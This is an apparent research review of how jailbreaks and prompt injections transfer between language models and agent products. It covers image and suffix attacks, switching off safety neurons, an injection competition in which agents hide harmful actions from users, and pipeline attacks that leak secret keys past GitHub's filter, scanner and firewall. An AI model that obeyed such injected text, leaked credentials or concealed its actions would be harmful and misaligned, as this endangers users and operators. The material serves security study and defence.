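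This is compatible with Angell and colleagues' finding that jailbreaks transfer more predictably between models with similar representations. They measured similarity by which prompts lie close together in each model, and a rotation does not change that. Ash and Birch would get a perfect similarity score, yet the internal attack would still fail. Text jailbreaks may need only this looser similarity, whereas attacks on activations need the two models to use the same directions.

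### Experiments on classifiers and language models

Gupta and colleagues first tested their explanation on ten image classifiers. All ten shared the ResNet18 design and the same training images, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. They searched for a single change that would make a classifier assign 20 images from one class to another.

Changes to the pixels worked about as well on the other classifiers as on the source classifier, or slightly less well, while changes to the internal activations transferred much less well. Activation changes at the first layer occasionally transferred a little, perhaps because the networks had diverged least there. Larger changes made the attack stronger on the source without improving transfer, and developing the attack on up to seven classifiers at once did not seem to help.

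For language models, the researchers used soft prompts, which are sequences of vectors (here, 80) fed directly into the model before the request. The vectors need not correspond to any words. A soft prompt can only carry over between models that use vectors of the same length, so the researchers sorted eight models into three groups by vector length. A soft prompt developed on one model hardly ever worked on another in its group. The attacks also worked inconsistently on the models they were developed on, which weakens the evidence.

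If the theory is right, soft prompts should transfer between models that use the same directions. To test this, the researchers briefly trained a small Llama 3 model on three datasets and saved 13 versions of it. Soft prompts consistently transferred between these versions, often with no loss of success. The average cosine similarity between two versions' activations was above 0.9, compared with less than 0.05 for independently developed models.

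A second measure, which ignores rotations, was as high as 0.99 for some pairs of independent models. This fits the theory, because two independent models can have the same overall structure but use different directions.

Soft prompts are not a direct threat to commercial services, because ordinary users cannot insert vectors into the model. They matter more for products built from open models, where an attacker may have a model closely related to the target.

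### Do images act like text or like activations?

Gupta and colleagues argue that an image acts more like a change to the activations than like text. Text reaches different models as similar kinds of tokens, but each model's projector converts images in its own way.

They found some support for this in 16 vision-language models from the collection that Schaeffer and colleagues had mainly used. In a test without images, text suffixes developed on two of these models had success rates from 0 to 100% on the others. Success tended to be higher on targets with the same language model as the source, whereas the type of vision encoder made little difference.

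They then gave the models ordinary images and compared their activations at three stages. Immediately after the projector, no two models had similar activations. By the last layer, models built on the same language model had similar activations again. The attack did transfer when the researchers applied it after the projector. A later version of the paper, *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, suggests that such mismatches between components act as a natural defence.

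The proof does not establish this, because an image is also an input that both models receive. If two models gave the same output for every image, they would share every image jailbreak, even if their projectors differed. So where the attacks failed to transfer, the models must have responded differently to the images. The projector is one plausible reason, but it cannot be the whole explanation, since Chameleon has no projector. Image classifiers also differ in how they convert pixels into activations, yet attacks transfer between them.

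Schaeffer and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the search has too much freedom. A suffix of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 160,000 allows about 10¹⁰⁴ possibilities. For an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with three colour values per pixel and 256 levels for each, the number of possibilities has almost two million digits. With so many images to choose from, a search can easily find one that exploits quirks of the attacked model. This would also explain why it took no longer to find an image that worked on eight models than on one.

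The two explanations are compatible. Projectors could create the quirks, and the freedom of the search could let attackers exploit them. But if that freedom is the main reason image jailbreaks don't transfer, restricting the search should make them transfer.

### Image jailbreaks that do transfer

In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2026) restricted the search by favouring smooth patterns that keep working when the image moves or rotates, and by aiming for an answer with a certain meaning instead of exact words. They report that a single image developed on one model worked across many requests and transferred to other models better than earlier attack images. The commercial models they targeted were small or older ones (GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku).

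In *Jailbreak Connectivity*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) report success rates on newer models. They developed images on Qwen3-VL-8B and tested them on two open models from other families. They compared their method with the earlier *FORCE* (2025), which tries to make images depend less on features specific to the source model.

| | Qwen3-VL-8B (source) | InternVL3.5-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
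| Plain request | 5.9% | 5.0% | 5.2% |
| *FORCE* | 72.5% | 66.1% | 74.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 74.6% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

With both methods, the images worked slightly better on Gemma than on the model they came from. Success also depended on the request. On InternVL3.5, Zhang and colleagues' images succeeded 87% of the time for hate speech but only 28% for malware.

The attack images also worked on two commercial models, with average success rates of 41.9% on GPT-5.6 and 47.1% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A simpler method, which writes the harmful request in the image as readable text, reached 17.3% and 19.7% on the same models.

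However, Zhang and colleagues' method relies only partly on transfer. For each target, it trains two small classifiers on that target's responses to earlier jailbreak images. One predicts whether the target will answer, and the other predicts whether the answer will be harmful. The search then favours images that both classifiers predict will work. An attacker must therefore collect responses from the target beforehand, and the resulting images are partly tailored to it.

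The *FORCE* results are better evidence of transfer in the strict sense, assuming the method uses nothing from the target. Its success rates on the two open targets were only about four percentage points below those of Zhang and colleagues' method.

The 2024 experiments may still be right. Schaeffer and colleagues looked for one image that would work for every request, which may be harder to transfer than an image made for a single request, as in Zhang and colleagues' method. Gupta and colleagues list this as one of several differences between the image attacks that transferred and those that failed, and say it is unclear which differences matter. But defenders can no longer assume that an image jailbreak developed on another model will fail.

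### How reliably do "universal" suffixes transfer?

Text jailbreaks also transfer less reliably than Zou and colleagues' 2023 results for "universal" suffixes suggested. In Meade and colleagues' later tests, transfer was inconsistent.

Rando and colleagues saw the same inconsistency with text suffixes, which they developed on the smaller Chameleon model to compare with their images. They tried the suffixes on 80 new requests.

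| Requests used to develop the suffix | Success on LLaVA-1.6 | Success on the larger Chameleon |
|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 8.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 21.3% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 41.3% | 6.3% |
| 20 | 7.5% | 5.0% |

On LLaVA, one suffix increased success almost fivefold, while another did slightly worse than no attack. Someone who tested only one of them could have concluded that suffixes transfer well or that they don't transfer at all, depending on which they chose.

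Belonging to the same family also didn't make transfer more likely here. The suffixes did worse on the larger Chameleon than on LLaVA, which has a different design. One likely reason is that the larger Chameleon refuses requests very readily. It refused 98.8% of the harmful requests without a suffix, compared with 85.0% for LLaVA, and the researchers note that Chameleon models often refuse harmless requests too.

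This test used different models and suffixes from the 2023 experiment, so it was not an exact repeat, but it does show that one suffix's success is a poor predictor of another's. "Universal" therefore overstates what a typical suffix can do, although an attacker does not have to rely on a typical one. If each suffix had an independent 10% chance of transferring well, an attacker with ten of them would have about a 65% chance of having at least one that did.

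### Does generating text by diffusion protect a model?

Earlier studies suggested that diffusion models have some protection, because jailbreaks made for ordinary models tended to work less well on them. In *Diffusion LLMs as Targets and Adversaries*, Dumitrescu, Lek and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether jailbreaks written by a diffusion model transfer to other models. They used LLaDA, a model trained as a diffusion model from the start, and steered it away from wording that activated its "safety neurons", the individual units that respond more strongly to harmful requests than to harmless ones. They did not query the target models while developing the prompts.

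The table shows success rates on 1,000 harmful requests.

| Type of target | Number of models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion | 2 | 85.9% | 88.8% |
| Open, one token at a time | 5 | 74.5% | 86.9% |
| Commercial, one token at a time | 5 | 52.4% | 76.6% |

The prompts worked on both types of model, but the commercial targets were the cheaper, mostly small versions, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The results do not show how well the prompts would work on those companies' strongest models.

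The researchers also tried up to five prompts per request and counted a success if any worked. The lowest success rate was 52.4%, on Claude 4.5 Haiku, which would correspond to about 14% per prompt if each prompt had the same independent chance of working. On a second set of 100 requests, the five-prompt rate for that model was 32%.

Some of the transfer probably came from the style of the prompts and not from anything specific to diffusion. The prompts used a persona and replaced openly harmful words with euphemisms, so they relied on ordinary language, which also helped jailbreaks carry over in Angell and colleagues' study. In a smaller test, prompts with these features but without the steering worked on 88% of requests to the small model Gemma-3-1B, and steering raised this to 96%. Steering made a much larger difference on Llama-3-8B, where success rose from 43% to 86%.

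Dumitrescu and colleagues show that a difference in how models generate text is not enough to stop an attack. They did not use the same method to develop prompts on an ordinary model and try them on diffusion models, so their study cannot show whether transfer is easier in one direction.

### Weaknesses inherited from an older model

Some diffusion models start from the weights of an ordinary language model. Dream and Fast-dLLM, for example, are versions of Qwen2.5 that were trained further to generate text by diffusion. Dumitrescu and colleagues found that many of the safety neurons stayed in the same places. Among the top 0.8% of units in each model, the overlap with Qwen2.5 was 30.9% for Dream and 41.8% for Fast-dLLM. LLaDA, which was not built from Qwen2.5, had no overlap.

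The researchers then switched off units in the diffusion models using only the locations they had found in Qwen2.5. On Dream, the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 1.9% to 73.2%. Fast-dLLM had complied with 7.0% of them before the change and complied with 86.3% afterwards. Accuracy on mathematical word problems fell by less than three percentage points on both models. The attack carries over even though it acts on internal activations, because the models still use many of the same units for the same purpose.

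Such an attack requires control of the model's weights or of the software that runs it. The researchers suggest defending against it by shuffling the order of the internal units when converting an ordinary model into a diffusion model. The shuffle leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the old locations useless to an attacker. It is one example of the matrix Q in Gupta and colleagues' proof.

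For the same reason, shuffling would not stop a text jailbreak. In the study, LLaDA and Qwen2.5 shared no safety neurons, yet prompts developed on LLaDA worked on 86.9% of requests to Qwen2.5. Shuffling also would not stop an attacker with full access from finding the units again. When the researchers located and switched off LLaDA's own safety neurons, attack success rose from 2.6% to 73.8%.

### Reasoning models and other designs

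Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before giving a final answer, which could in principle help them notice that a request is harmful. This did not protect QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Dumitrescu and colleagues included in a separate comparison. Their prompts succeeded on 92.3% of requests to it, within the range of 83.3 to 94.9% for the other three targets.

Attacks can also target a model's reasoning. Wang and Wang (2026), in *Reasoning-targeted Jailbreak Attacks on Large Reasoning Models*, placed harmful content in the intermediate steps of DeepSeek R1, Qwen2.5-Max and o4-mini without changing the final answer. The average success rate was 83.6%, and a judge that read only the final answers would have missed these attacks.

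Neither study compares the same model with and without reasoning, so they don't show whether reasoning makes attacks more or less likely to transfer. The effect may depend on the attack, since better reasoning can help a model decode a harmful request written in a cipher.

These studies also do not isolate the effects of mixture-of-experts or state-space designs. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, and state-space models keep a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. To measure either effect, researchers would need to compare models that differ in design but have the same training data and safety training.

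## Do attacks found on weak models work on strong ones?

Attacks found on weak models rarely work on strong ones, if "strong" means hard to attack, but attacks that break a strong model usually work on weaker ones. In a large public test on agents, attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant of 13 models, worked on 44 to 81% of tries against other models. Attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, a much easier model to break, worked on 0% of tries against Opus. An attacker may still break a strong model by trying many attacks found on weak ones, or by practising on a model of intermediate resistance.

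Capable models can still be vulnerable to attack. Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the UK AI Security Institute, that capability benchmark scores explain only about 10% of the variation in how well models resist jailbreaks.

### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The agent results come from a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes, which the security company Gray Swan ran with several AI developers and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and that 8,648 succeeded.

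In each scenario, a user gives an agent an ordinary task, and the attacker controls one piece of data the agent will read. The attacker has to make the agent take a particular harmful action. In one, the user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the attacker uses injected text to try to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

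An attack usually had to pass two tests. First, a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, for example by calling a certain tool with certain details. Then a language model read the agent's final answer and scored it from 0 to 10 on one to three criteria, such as whether the answer gave the user any sign of the attack. Every score had to clear a threshold of 7. Thirty-two scenarios used both tests, seven used only the first, and two used only the second.

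Dziemian and colleagues report an overall attack success rate of 3.2% across all attempts, including drafts that participants never submitted for judging. The rate would be 12.8% if they counted only the 67,634 submitted attacks. Across all attempts, the rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from a pilot round. Attacks succeeded against Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios and against Gemini in all of them.

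Because of the second test, these figures understate how often agents did harm. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but only about 53% of those attempts also passed the check on the answer, compared with 24% for Opus. The overall rate of harmful actions is more relevant to an operator who cares about a deleted file whether or not the agent reports deleting it.

In other ways the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants saw the whole conversation up to the point of the injection, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch the agent's response and try again. The organisers asked providers to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound for attacks that get a single turn. That seems right for an average attempt, but not for a patient attacker, because successes kept rising roughly in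 line with attempts, and participants did not run out of easy scenarios or ideas.

Anthropic proposed the competition, and staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta co-wrote the paper. Their involvement is less of a concern because participants did not know which model they were attacking. The organisers gave each participant a different set of false names for the models. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers.

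### Tool, coding and computer-use agents

Of the 41 scenarios, 18 covered agents that call tools such as a shopping or calendar service, 15 covered agents that work on code, and 8 covered agents that operate a screen with a mouse and keyboard.

| Type of agent | Success rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 4.82% | 0.6% | 8.9% |
| Computer use | 3.13% | 1.1% | 16.2% |
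| Coding | 2.51% | – | – |

Almost every model was most vulnerable when using tools. Opus and Gemini were exceptions, so testing only tool-using agents would have underestimated their vulnerability.

Coding agents are not necessarily safer. The organisers built the coding scenarios from records of real coding sessions, whereas a language model or a fixed script supplied many of the tool results in the tool-use scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios looked more like the material the models saw in safety training. The harmful actions also differed between settings, and some may have been harder to bring about.

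The researchers sorted the attack attempts into 27 broad techniques and listed the three most successful for each type of agent. Only one technique appeared on more than one list. A technique that works well on a company's email assistant may therefore not work as well on its coding agent, even if both run the same model.

### Rerunning the successful attacks

To measure transfer, Dziemian and colleagues took up to nine successful attacks for each pair of model and scenario, 2,679 in all. They ran each attack once on all 13 models in the competition and on two others, Gemini 3 Pro and a version of Kimi K2 that does not reason before answering. Four models cannot read images, so they received only the 2,449 attacks that did not involve a screen.

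The table gives part of the resulting transfer matrix.

| Source of the attacks | Number rerun | Success on Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44 | At least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 | Over 10% | Up to 69% |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 454 | 1–5% | Over 10% on every model |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 276 | 0% | 1% on Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on less resistant models |

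The "at least 50%" in the top row means that some attacks failed when the researchers repeated them on the very model they had broken. Models choose their words partly at random, so a success can be luck. This makes the transfer figures more impressive than they look. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a review of research on jailbreaks, define a transfer ratio,

γ = η / α,

where η is the success rate on the target and α the rate on the source. If α for the Opus attacks were 50%, a target on which 60% of them worked would have a ratio of 1.2. The attacks would then work better on that target than on Opus itself.

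The researchers also pooled all 2,679 attacks and calculated the share that worked on each target, which was 53% for Qwen3 VL and 2.5% for Opus. The pool includes attacks from the target itself, which raises these figures. About 67 attacks worked on Opus, and at least 22 of those came from Opus, so at most about 1.7% of the attacks from other models worked on it.

The same adjustment helps compare old and new models. Gemini 3 Pro was vulnerable to 16% of the attacks and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to 45%. Part of that gap arises because participants developed 344 of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro and none on Gemini 3 Pro. But even assuming all 344 worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 37% of the others did too, so Gemini 3 Pro was more resistant to these attacks. These results don't show how well it would resist attacks developed on it.

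In the competition, 30% of the attacks worked on the reasoning version of Kimi K2 and 35% on the non-reasoning version, which hints that reasoning helps a model resist attacks. The true difference may be somewhat larger, since 211 of the attacks were found on the reasoning version and none on the other. But this is only one pair of models, and the two may differ in more than whether they reason. The organisers switched reasoning off for most of the other models, so the study gives little idea of how those would perform with it on.

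### How solid is the asymmetry?

Only 44 attacks came from Opus. If 60% of them work on a target, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 45% to 73%, so most of the differences between targets in that row could be due to chance. The real uncertainty is greater, because the calculation treats the attacks as independent. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity, so several of the 44 may be one person's variations on a single idea.

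Participants could also adapt an attack they found on one model for the next, and both versions could end up in the sample. If one version then works on the model the other was written for, that partly reflects the attacker's own efforts to make the attack work there. This would inflate measured transfer in general, but it does not obviously explain why transfer is so much better in one direction.

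The rows also cover different scenarios, which makes them harder to compare. Participants broke Opus in only about a third of the scenarios, and these may be the ones where any model is easy to break. Qwen3 VL's 276 attacks must come from at least 31 scenarios, since the researchers took no more than nine from each, so many of those attacks come from scenarios where nobody broke Opus. Some of the asymmetry may therefore come from the difficulty of the scenarios and not from the attacks. Comparing the two models only on scenarios where participants broke both would show how much.

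The direction of the result is probably still right. It appears throughout the matrix. Even among the more resistant models, nearly every target was more vulnerable to attacks from sources that were harder to break. The Llama and Qwen suffixes described earlier showed the same pattern.

### Why would attacks carry over in only one direction?

Dziemian and colleagues think that an attack can overcome strong safety training only if it exploits a more fundamental weakness in how models follow instructions. Simpler tricks work on weak models but do not carry over to strong ones.

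The asymmetry doesn't require two sorts of attack, however. Suppose that every attack has a strength s, every model has a resistance r, and an attack works whenever s > r. Any attack that works on the more resistant of two models will then work on the less resistant one. In the other direction, the share that carries over is

P(s > r_strong) / P(s > r_weak).

If we use the competition's success rates as these probabilities, this simple model predicts that 0.5 / 8.5, or about 6%, of the attacks that work on Gemini 2.5 Pro also work on Opus. It predicts 100% transfer from Opus to Gemini 2.5 Pro, even though the attacks differ only in degree.

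It also helps explain the 0% for Qwen3 VL. An average attempt on Opus during the competition succeeded 0.5% of the time. At that rate, 276 attacks would produce between one and two successes on average, and none about a quarter of the time. The published figure is rounded, so there may even have been one success. The result therefore shows that success on Qwen was no sign that an attack would work on Opus, but not that attacks that worked on Qwen were worse than average against Opus.

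By contrast, attacks that had worked on GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 succeeded 1 to 5% of the time on Opus, two to ten times the average rate. The comparison is rough because the average includes unfinished drafts, but it suggests that an attacker gains more from practising on a fairly resistant model than on a weak one.

CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, a summary by the US government institute that took part in the analysis, makes the stronger claim that attacks on robust models are likely to transfer to less robust ones, "but not the other way around". That fits the results for Qwen3 VL and Opus, but defenders should not treat it as a guarantee, because even a low success rate can still let some attacks through when many are tried.

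### Near-identical attacks that worked on nine models

Some attacks worked in several scenarios with only small changes of wording. Dziemian and colleagues turned each successful attack into a vector that represents its meaning, and linked any two whose vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.8. They found five groups of linked attacks that each covered at least three scenarios.

The largest group contained 63 attacks, all of which presented the agent's situation as a simulation. Together they worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. The other four groups each had 6 to 19 attacks and covered three to eight scenarios.

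The researchers conclude that the weakness lies in something the models share, such as the way developers train them to follow instructions. That is plausible for the nine models, but the finding is weaker evidence of transfer than the matrix, because a single participant wrote all 63 attacks and could adjust the wording whenever the model or scenario changed. The group shows that the technique needed little adaptation, but not that any one payload worked in all 21 scenarios. It also leaves out four of the 13 models.

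The distinction may hardly matter to defenders, because a filter that blocks one exact payload would miss the other 62, and the person who wrote them evidently found it easy to produce more.

### The 2025 competition

The Arena followed a larger contest, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which collected 1.8 million attacks over one month on agents running 22 models. More than 60,000 of the attacks made an agent break its rules. The paper also reports that attacks often transferred between models, and that an agent's resistance had almost no relation to its model's size, capability or computing budget. In the 2026 data, the correlation between the 13 models' attack success rates and their scores on a test of graduate-level science was also weak (−0.31) and could easily be chance.

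The overall success rates of the two competitions are almost the same, at 3.3% and 3.2%, but this does not mean that agents made no progress, because the 2025 rules should have made attacks easier. In 2025 an attack did not have to stay hidden from the user, and the attacker could also be the user. In one example from *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, a user persuades a medical assistant over several messages to open another patient's records. The 2026 participants could only plant text in data and had one turn.

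Zou, Lin and colleagues built a benchmark from the attacks they collected, and its attacks had success rates near 100% on every agent they tested, far above the 2.5% for Opus 4.5 a year later. Newer models are one likely reason for the difference. Another is the choice of attacks, since the most effective attacks from a large contest are a much harder test than an even sample of everything that worked once. The 2026 researchers sampled up to nine successes from each model and scenario, so their set included many attacks on weak models. More than a third came from successes against Gemini 2.5 Pro, Nova 1 Premier and Qwen3 VL, and less than 2% from successes against Opus.

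### The same asymmetry in chat jailbreaks

*ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in jailbreaks. Its search program invents an earlier conversation so that a harmful request looks like a natural continuation, and it makes up to 100 attempts per request. The researchers took successful attacks from each of four open models and replayed them on the other three. A language model rated the answers from 0 to 5, and a 4 (nearly complete instructions) counted as success.

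The table lists the models from most to least resistant, going by their average success rate under five attack methods.

| Developed on ↓, tried on → | gpt-oss 120B | gpt-oss 20B | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss 120B | – | 72% | 46% | 70% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 24% | – | 70% | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 8% | – | 92% |
| Qwen3 8B | 2% | 16% | 64% | – |

The average transfer rate is 72% from a more resistant model to a less resistant one and 20% in the other direction. Transfer to the less resistant model was higher in all six pairs. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues note that transfer does not simply follow size, since attacks from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 did much better on the 70-billion-parameter Llama than on the smaller gpt-oss. Differences in resistance explain most of this result, because this Llama model was easier to break than either gpt-oss model.

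This matrix also avoids some of the Arena's problems. A program developed the attacks separately on each model, so no human carried ideas from one model to another. It started from the same 50 harmful requests each time. But the number of attacks is again small, and the judge, gpt-oss 120B, was also one of the targets.

Differences in how well models resist attacks don't fully explain which attacks carry over. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran two versions of a search on Qwen2.5-14B. The first looked for the most effective attacks, and the second for attacks at points where a small change would alter the model's behaviour most. The first version did better on Qwen2.5-14B, with 64.5% against 58.0% in a matched test, but the second did better on every other target, for example by 25.5% to 16.1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5. If attacks differed only in strength, the ones that did best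 on the source model should also have done best elsewhere. Perhaps the first search found attacks that relied more on the quirks of the source model, as seems to happen with jailbreak images.

### Why do some studies find over 90% transfer and others about 20%?

Several chat studies from 2026 tested how attacks transfer to or from Claude models, with very different results. In *ICON* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2026), prompts developed on Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked on GPT-4o 95.9% of the time and on Llama 4 92.3% of the time. In Wu and colleagues' study, prompts developed on Qwen2.5-14B worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 20.8% of the time, averaged over the two searches. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed their 40 best attacks from gpt-oss 120B on other models. These worked 90% of the time on GPT-4o mini and 70% on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 15.0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 17.5% on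 Claude Opus 4.7.

The direction of transfer explains much of this conflict. The high figures are for attacks transferred from Claude to other models, and the low ones are for attacks transferred to Claude. If Claude is the more resistant model, these results show the same asymmetry.

It does not explain everything, because Lin and colleagues also broke Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 97.0% of requests by attacking it directly. *Obscure but Effective* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) used prompts in classical Chinese and had a 100% success rate on the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet and five other models. In its transfer tests, which left out Claude, prompts developed on one model succeeded on each of the others 76 to 96% of the time.

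| Study | Attacks tried on new models | What counted as success | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Prompts that had worked on the source | A score of 0.25 out of 1 | 67.9% from GPT-4o to Qwen-Max, 95.9% from Claude to GPT-4o |
| Huang and colleagues | Prompts developed for 50 requests | In effect, 3 out of 5 with no refusal phrase | 76–96% |
| Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues | 40 attacks with the top score on the source | 4 out of 5 | 15–90% |
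| Wu and colleagues | Prompts optimized on one source | A fixed "unsafe" threshold | 20.8–60.6% |

The choice of which attacks to replay limits how often the replay can succeed. Lin and colleagues replayed only prompts that had already succeeded, so there was some evidence that each one was effective. Wu and colleagues' attacks worked on their own source about 60% of the time, and a replay of the whole set would be unlikely to do better elsewhere. Selecting strong attacks doesn't ensure that they carry over, though. Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues replayed only top-scoring attacks and still rarely broke Claude.

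The judge's threshold for success can matter just as much. When Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues required a score of 5 instead of 4, the success rate on the same GPT-5 answers fell from 70% to 17.5%. Huang and colleagues report a 100% success rate on all six models, but answers from Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged only 3.14 out of 5, while those from the other five averaged more than 4.7. A stricter threshold would probably have made Claude look much more resistant. A lenient threshold doesn't explain Lin and colleagues' result in the same way, since their average score on Claude was 0.87 out of 1.

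The more likely explanation there is the number of tries. When Lin and colleagues attack a model directly, their program reads each refusal, rewrites the prompt and, if that fails, changes the whole setting of the conversation. A replayed attack is not adapted in this way. The 97.0% is therefore the success rate of a persistent attacker with access to the target, while the 17.5% is the rate for an attacker who has to succeed without practice. Repetition alone would close much of the gap. An attacker who tried five different attacks per request, each with an independent 17.5% chance of working, would succeed on about 62% of requests.

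Huang and colleagues' program sent an average of 1.1 to 1.5 prompts per request before one worked on the five models in the matrix. With so few tries, the prompts were scarcely adjusted to the model they were developed on, so the matrix mostly measures how well the technique works on five models that it breaks easily. Because the models did not clearly differ in resistance, an asymmetry was also unlikely to appear.

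The studies also used different versions of the models. GPT-4o, the target in several of the highest results, dates from 2024, and a result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is weak evidence about Claude Opus 4.7. When researchers attack a commercial model through its provider's service, filters around the model may stop some attacks. Wu and colleagues give this as one of several possible reasons for their low figure on Claude, but did not try to separate their effects.

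Targets also differ in how often the attack prompts work before any optimization. The prompts that Wu and colleagues' search started from already worked on 35.4% of requests to Qwen3.5-9B and 21.4% of requests to Llama 3.1 8B. Optimizing them on another model raised those rates to 60.6% and 41.2%, gains of 25 and 20 points. So 14 of the 19 points separating the two models were there before optimization. Across the six open targets for which both figures are available, the gain was between 20 and 28 points.

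### Do small open models give attackers a way into frontier systems?

A recent claim seems to contradict the asymmetry. In CyberScoop's Safe Mode interview *Jailbreaks, sandboxes, and the limits of AI safeguards* (24 September 2026), the guest explains how jailbreaks found on small open-weight models "transferred straight to frontier systems", according to the interview's description. The description includes no model names or success rates.

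The claim that attacks found on weak models work on strong ones is believable if it means that some jailbreaks have done so. Wu and colleagues' attacks came from an open model with 14 billion parameters, and about a fifth of them worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Prompts that Dumitrescu and colleagues developed on an open diffusion model worked on several commercial models, though mostly the smaller ones. An attacker needs only one success and can practise on an open model for as long as they like without anyone noticing.

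Jailbreaks from small models don't usually work on frontier systems. Only 2% of the attacks from Qwen3 8B worked on gpt-oss 120B, which is itself far from the frontier. People who search for jailbreaks also tend to talk about the ones that transferred, so readers can't tell from these accounts how many attempts failed first.

How hard the open model is to break probably matters more than its size. The attacks tested on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash were developed on an open model that was hard to break, and attacks from easier open models might have worked much less often. None of these studies tested the strongest models available at the end of 2026, so it is unknown how often attacks from any open model work on them.

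## Why does the same flaw turn up in many agent products?

Competing companies build their agents from many of the same parts. The agents load similar configuration files, run commands through the same shells, use the same version-control software and ask for permission in similar dialogs. If a shared part handles untrusted data badly, one attack idea can work on several products, even if their models have no weakness in common. A better model makes some of these attacks less likely to succeed, but others take effect before the model produces any text.

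### How untrusted text becomes an action

Most of the cases below involve agents that write or review software. Programmers keep a project's files in a repository, often on the website GitHub. Outsiders can report a problem by opening an issue, or propose a change by opening a pull request. Either can start a build pipeline, which is software that automatically runs jobs such as testing the change. Many projects now run an agent in this pipeline to sort issues or review pull requests. They give the agent a token, a kind of password that lets it act on the repository.

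In December 2025 Daelman, in *PromptPwnd*, showed how this could go wrong in the pipeline for Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent. The attack had four steps:

1. The pipeline copied the title and text of a new issue into the model's prompt.
2. The model treated instructions hidden in the issue as part of its task.
3. The model called a tool for editing issues, which the harness allowed because the agent's job was to sort them.
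4. The edit put the pipeline's secret keys into the text of the issue, where anyone could read them.

Daelman's team at the security company Aikido tried this only on a private copy, with test keys. The pipeline already had a standard protection that stops the shell, the program that executes typed commands, from running the text of an issue as a command. This did not prevent the attack, because the model read the text and issued the command itself.

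In other products, a display feature can take the place of the tool. Some chat windows automatically load any image the model's answer refers to. If hidden instructions make the model put private text into the image's web address, the window sends that text to the address's owner when it loads the image.

The chance that such an attack succeeds is the product of four probabilities, each of which assumes that the earlier steps have worked:

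P(success) = P(text reaches the model) · P(model follows it) · P(harness allows the action) · P(data gets out).

Changing the model mainly changes the second factor. The other three depend on the harness, and a defender who reduces any of them to zero stops the attack whatever the model does.

### One flaw in several companies' pipelines

Daelman found that pipelines built on Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference could have the same weakness, depending on their settings. By default, Claude Code and Codex run only when the person who triggers them has permission to change the repository. A project can turn this protection off, but with Codex it must also weaken a second setting before the attack works.

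Google fixed its own pipeline within four days. The fix didn't protect other projects with similar pipelines, whose owners had to find and correct the problem themselves. Aikido, which sells tools for finding such flaws, counted at least five Fortune 500 companies among those exposed.

In April 2026 the security engineer Aonan Guan published an attack method called "Comment and Control". According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, it worked on agents from Anthropic, Google and GitHub. Guan adapted the technique to each product, with different text and a different hiding place, rather than reusing one payload.

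ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control* (2026), a copy of Guan's post, describes how the companies' responses differed. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity. It blocked the program that Guan had used to read the keys and added a warning to its documentation, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan pointed out that another common command would reveal the same information. Google accepted the report and paid a $1,337 reward. GitHub closed the report as a known issue, then reopened it after Guan supplied evidence from the product's code. It paid $500 and called the problem an architectural limitation that it was looking for ways to restrict.

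GitHub's agent had three protections meant to stop the keys from leaking, and Guan got past all of them. A filter removed the keys from one running program but left them in others that the agent could inspect. A scanner checked outgoing files for keys but recognised them only in their usual format. A firewall limited the agent's network connections but had to allow connections to GitHub, and the keys left through those.

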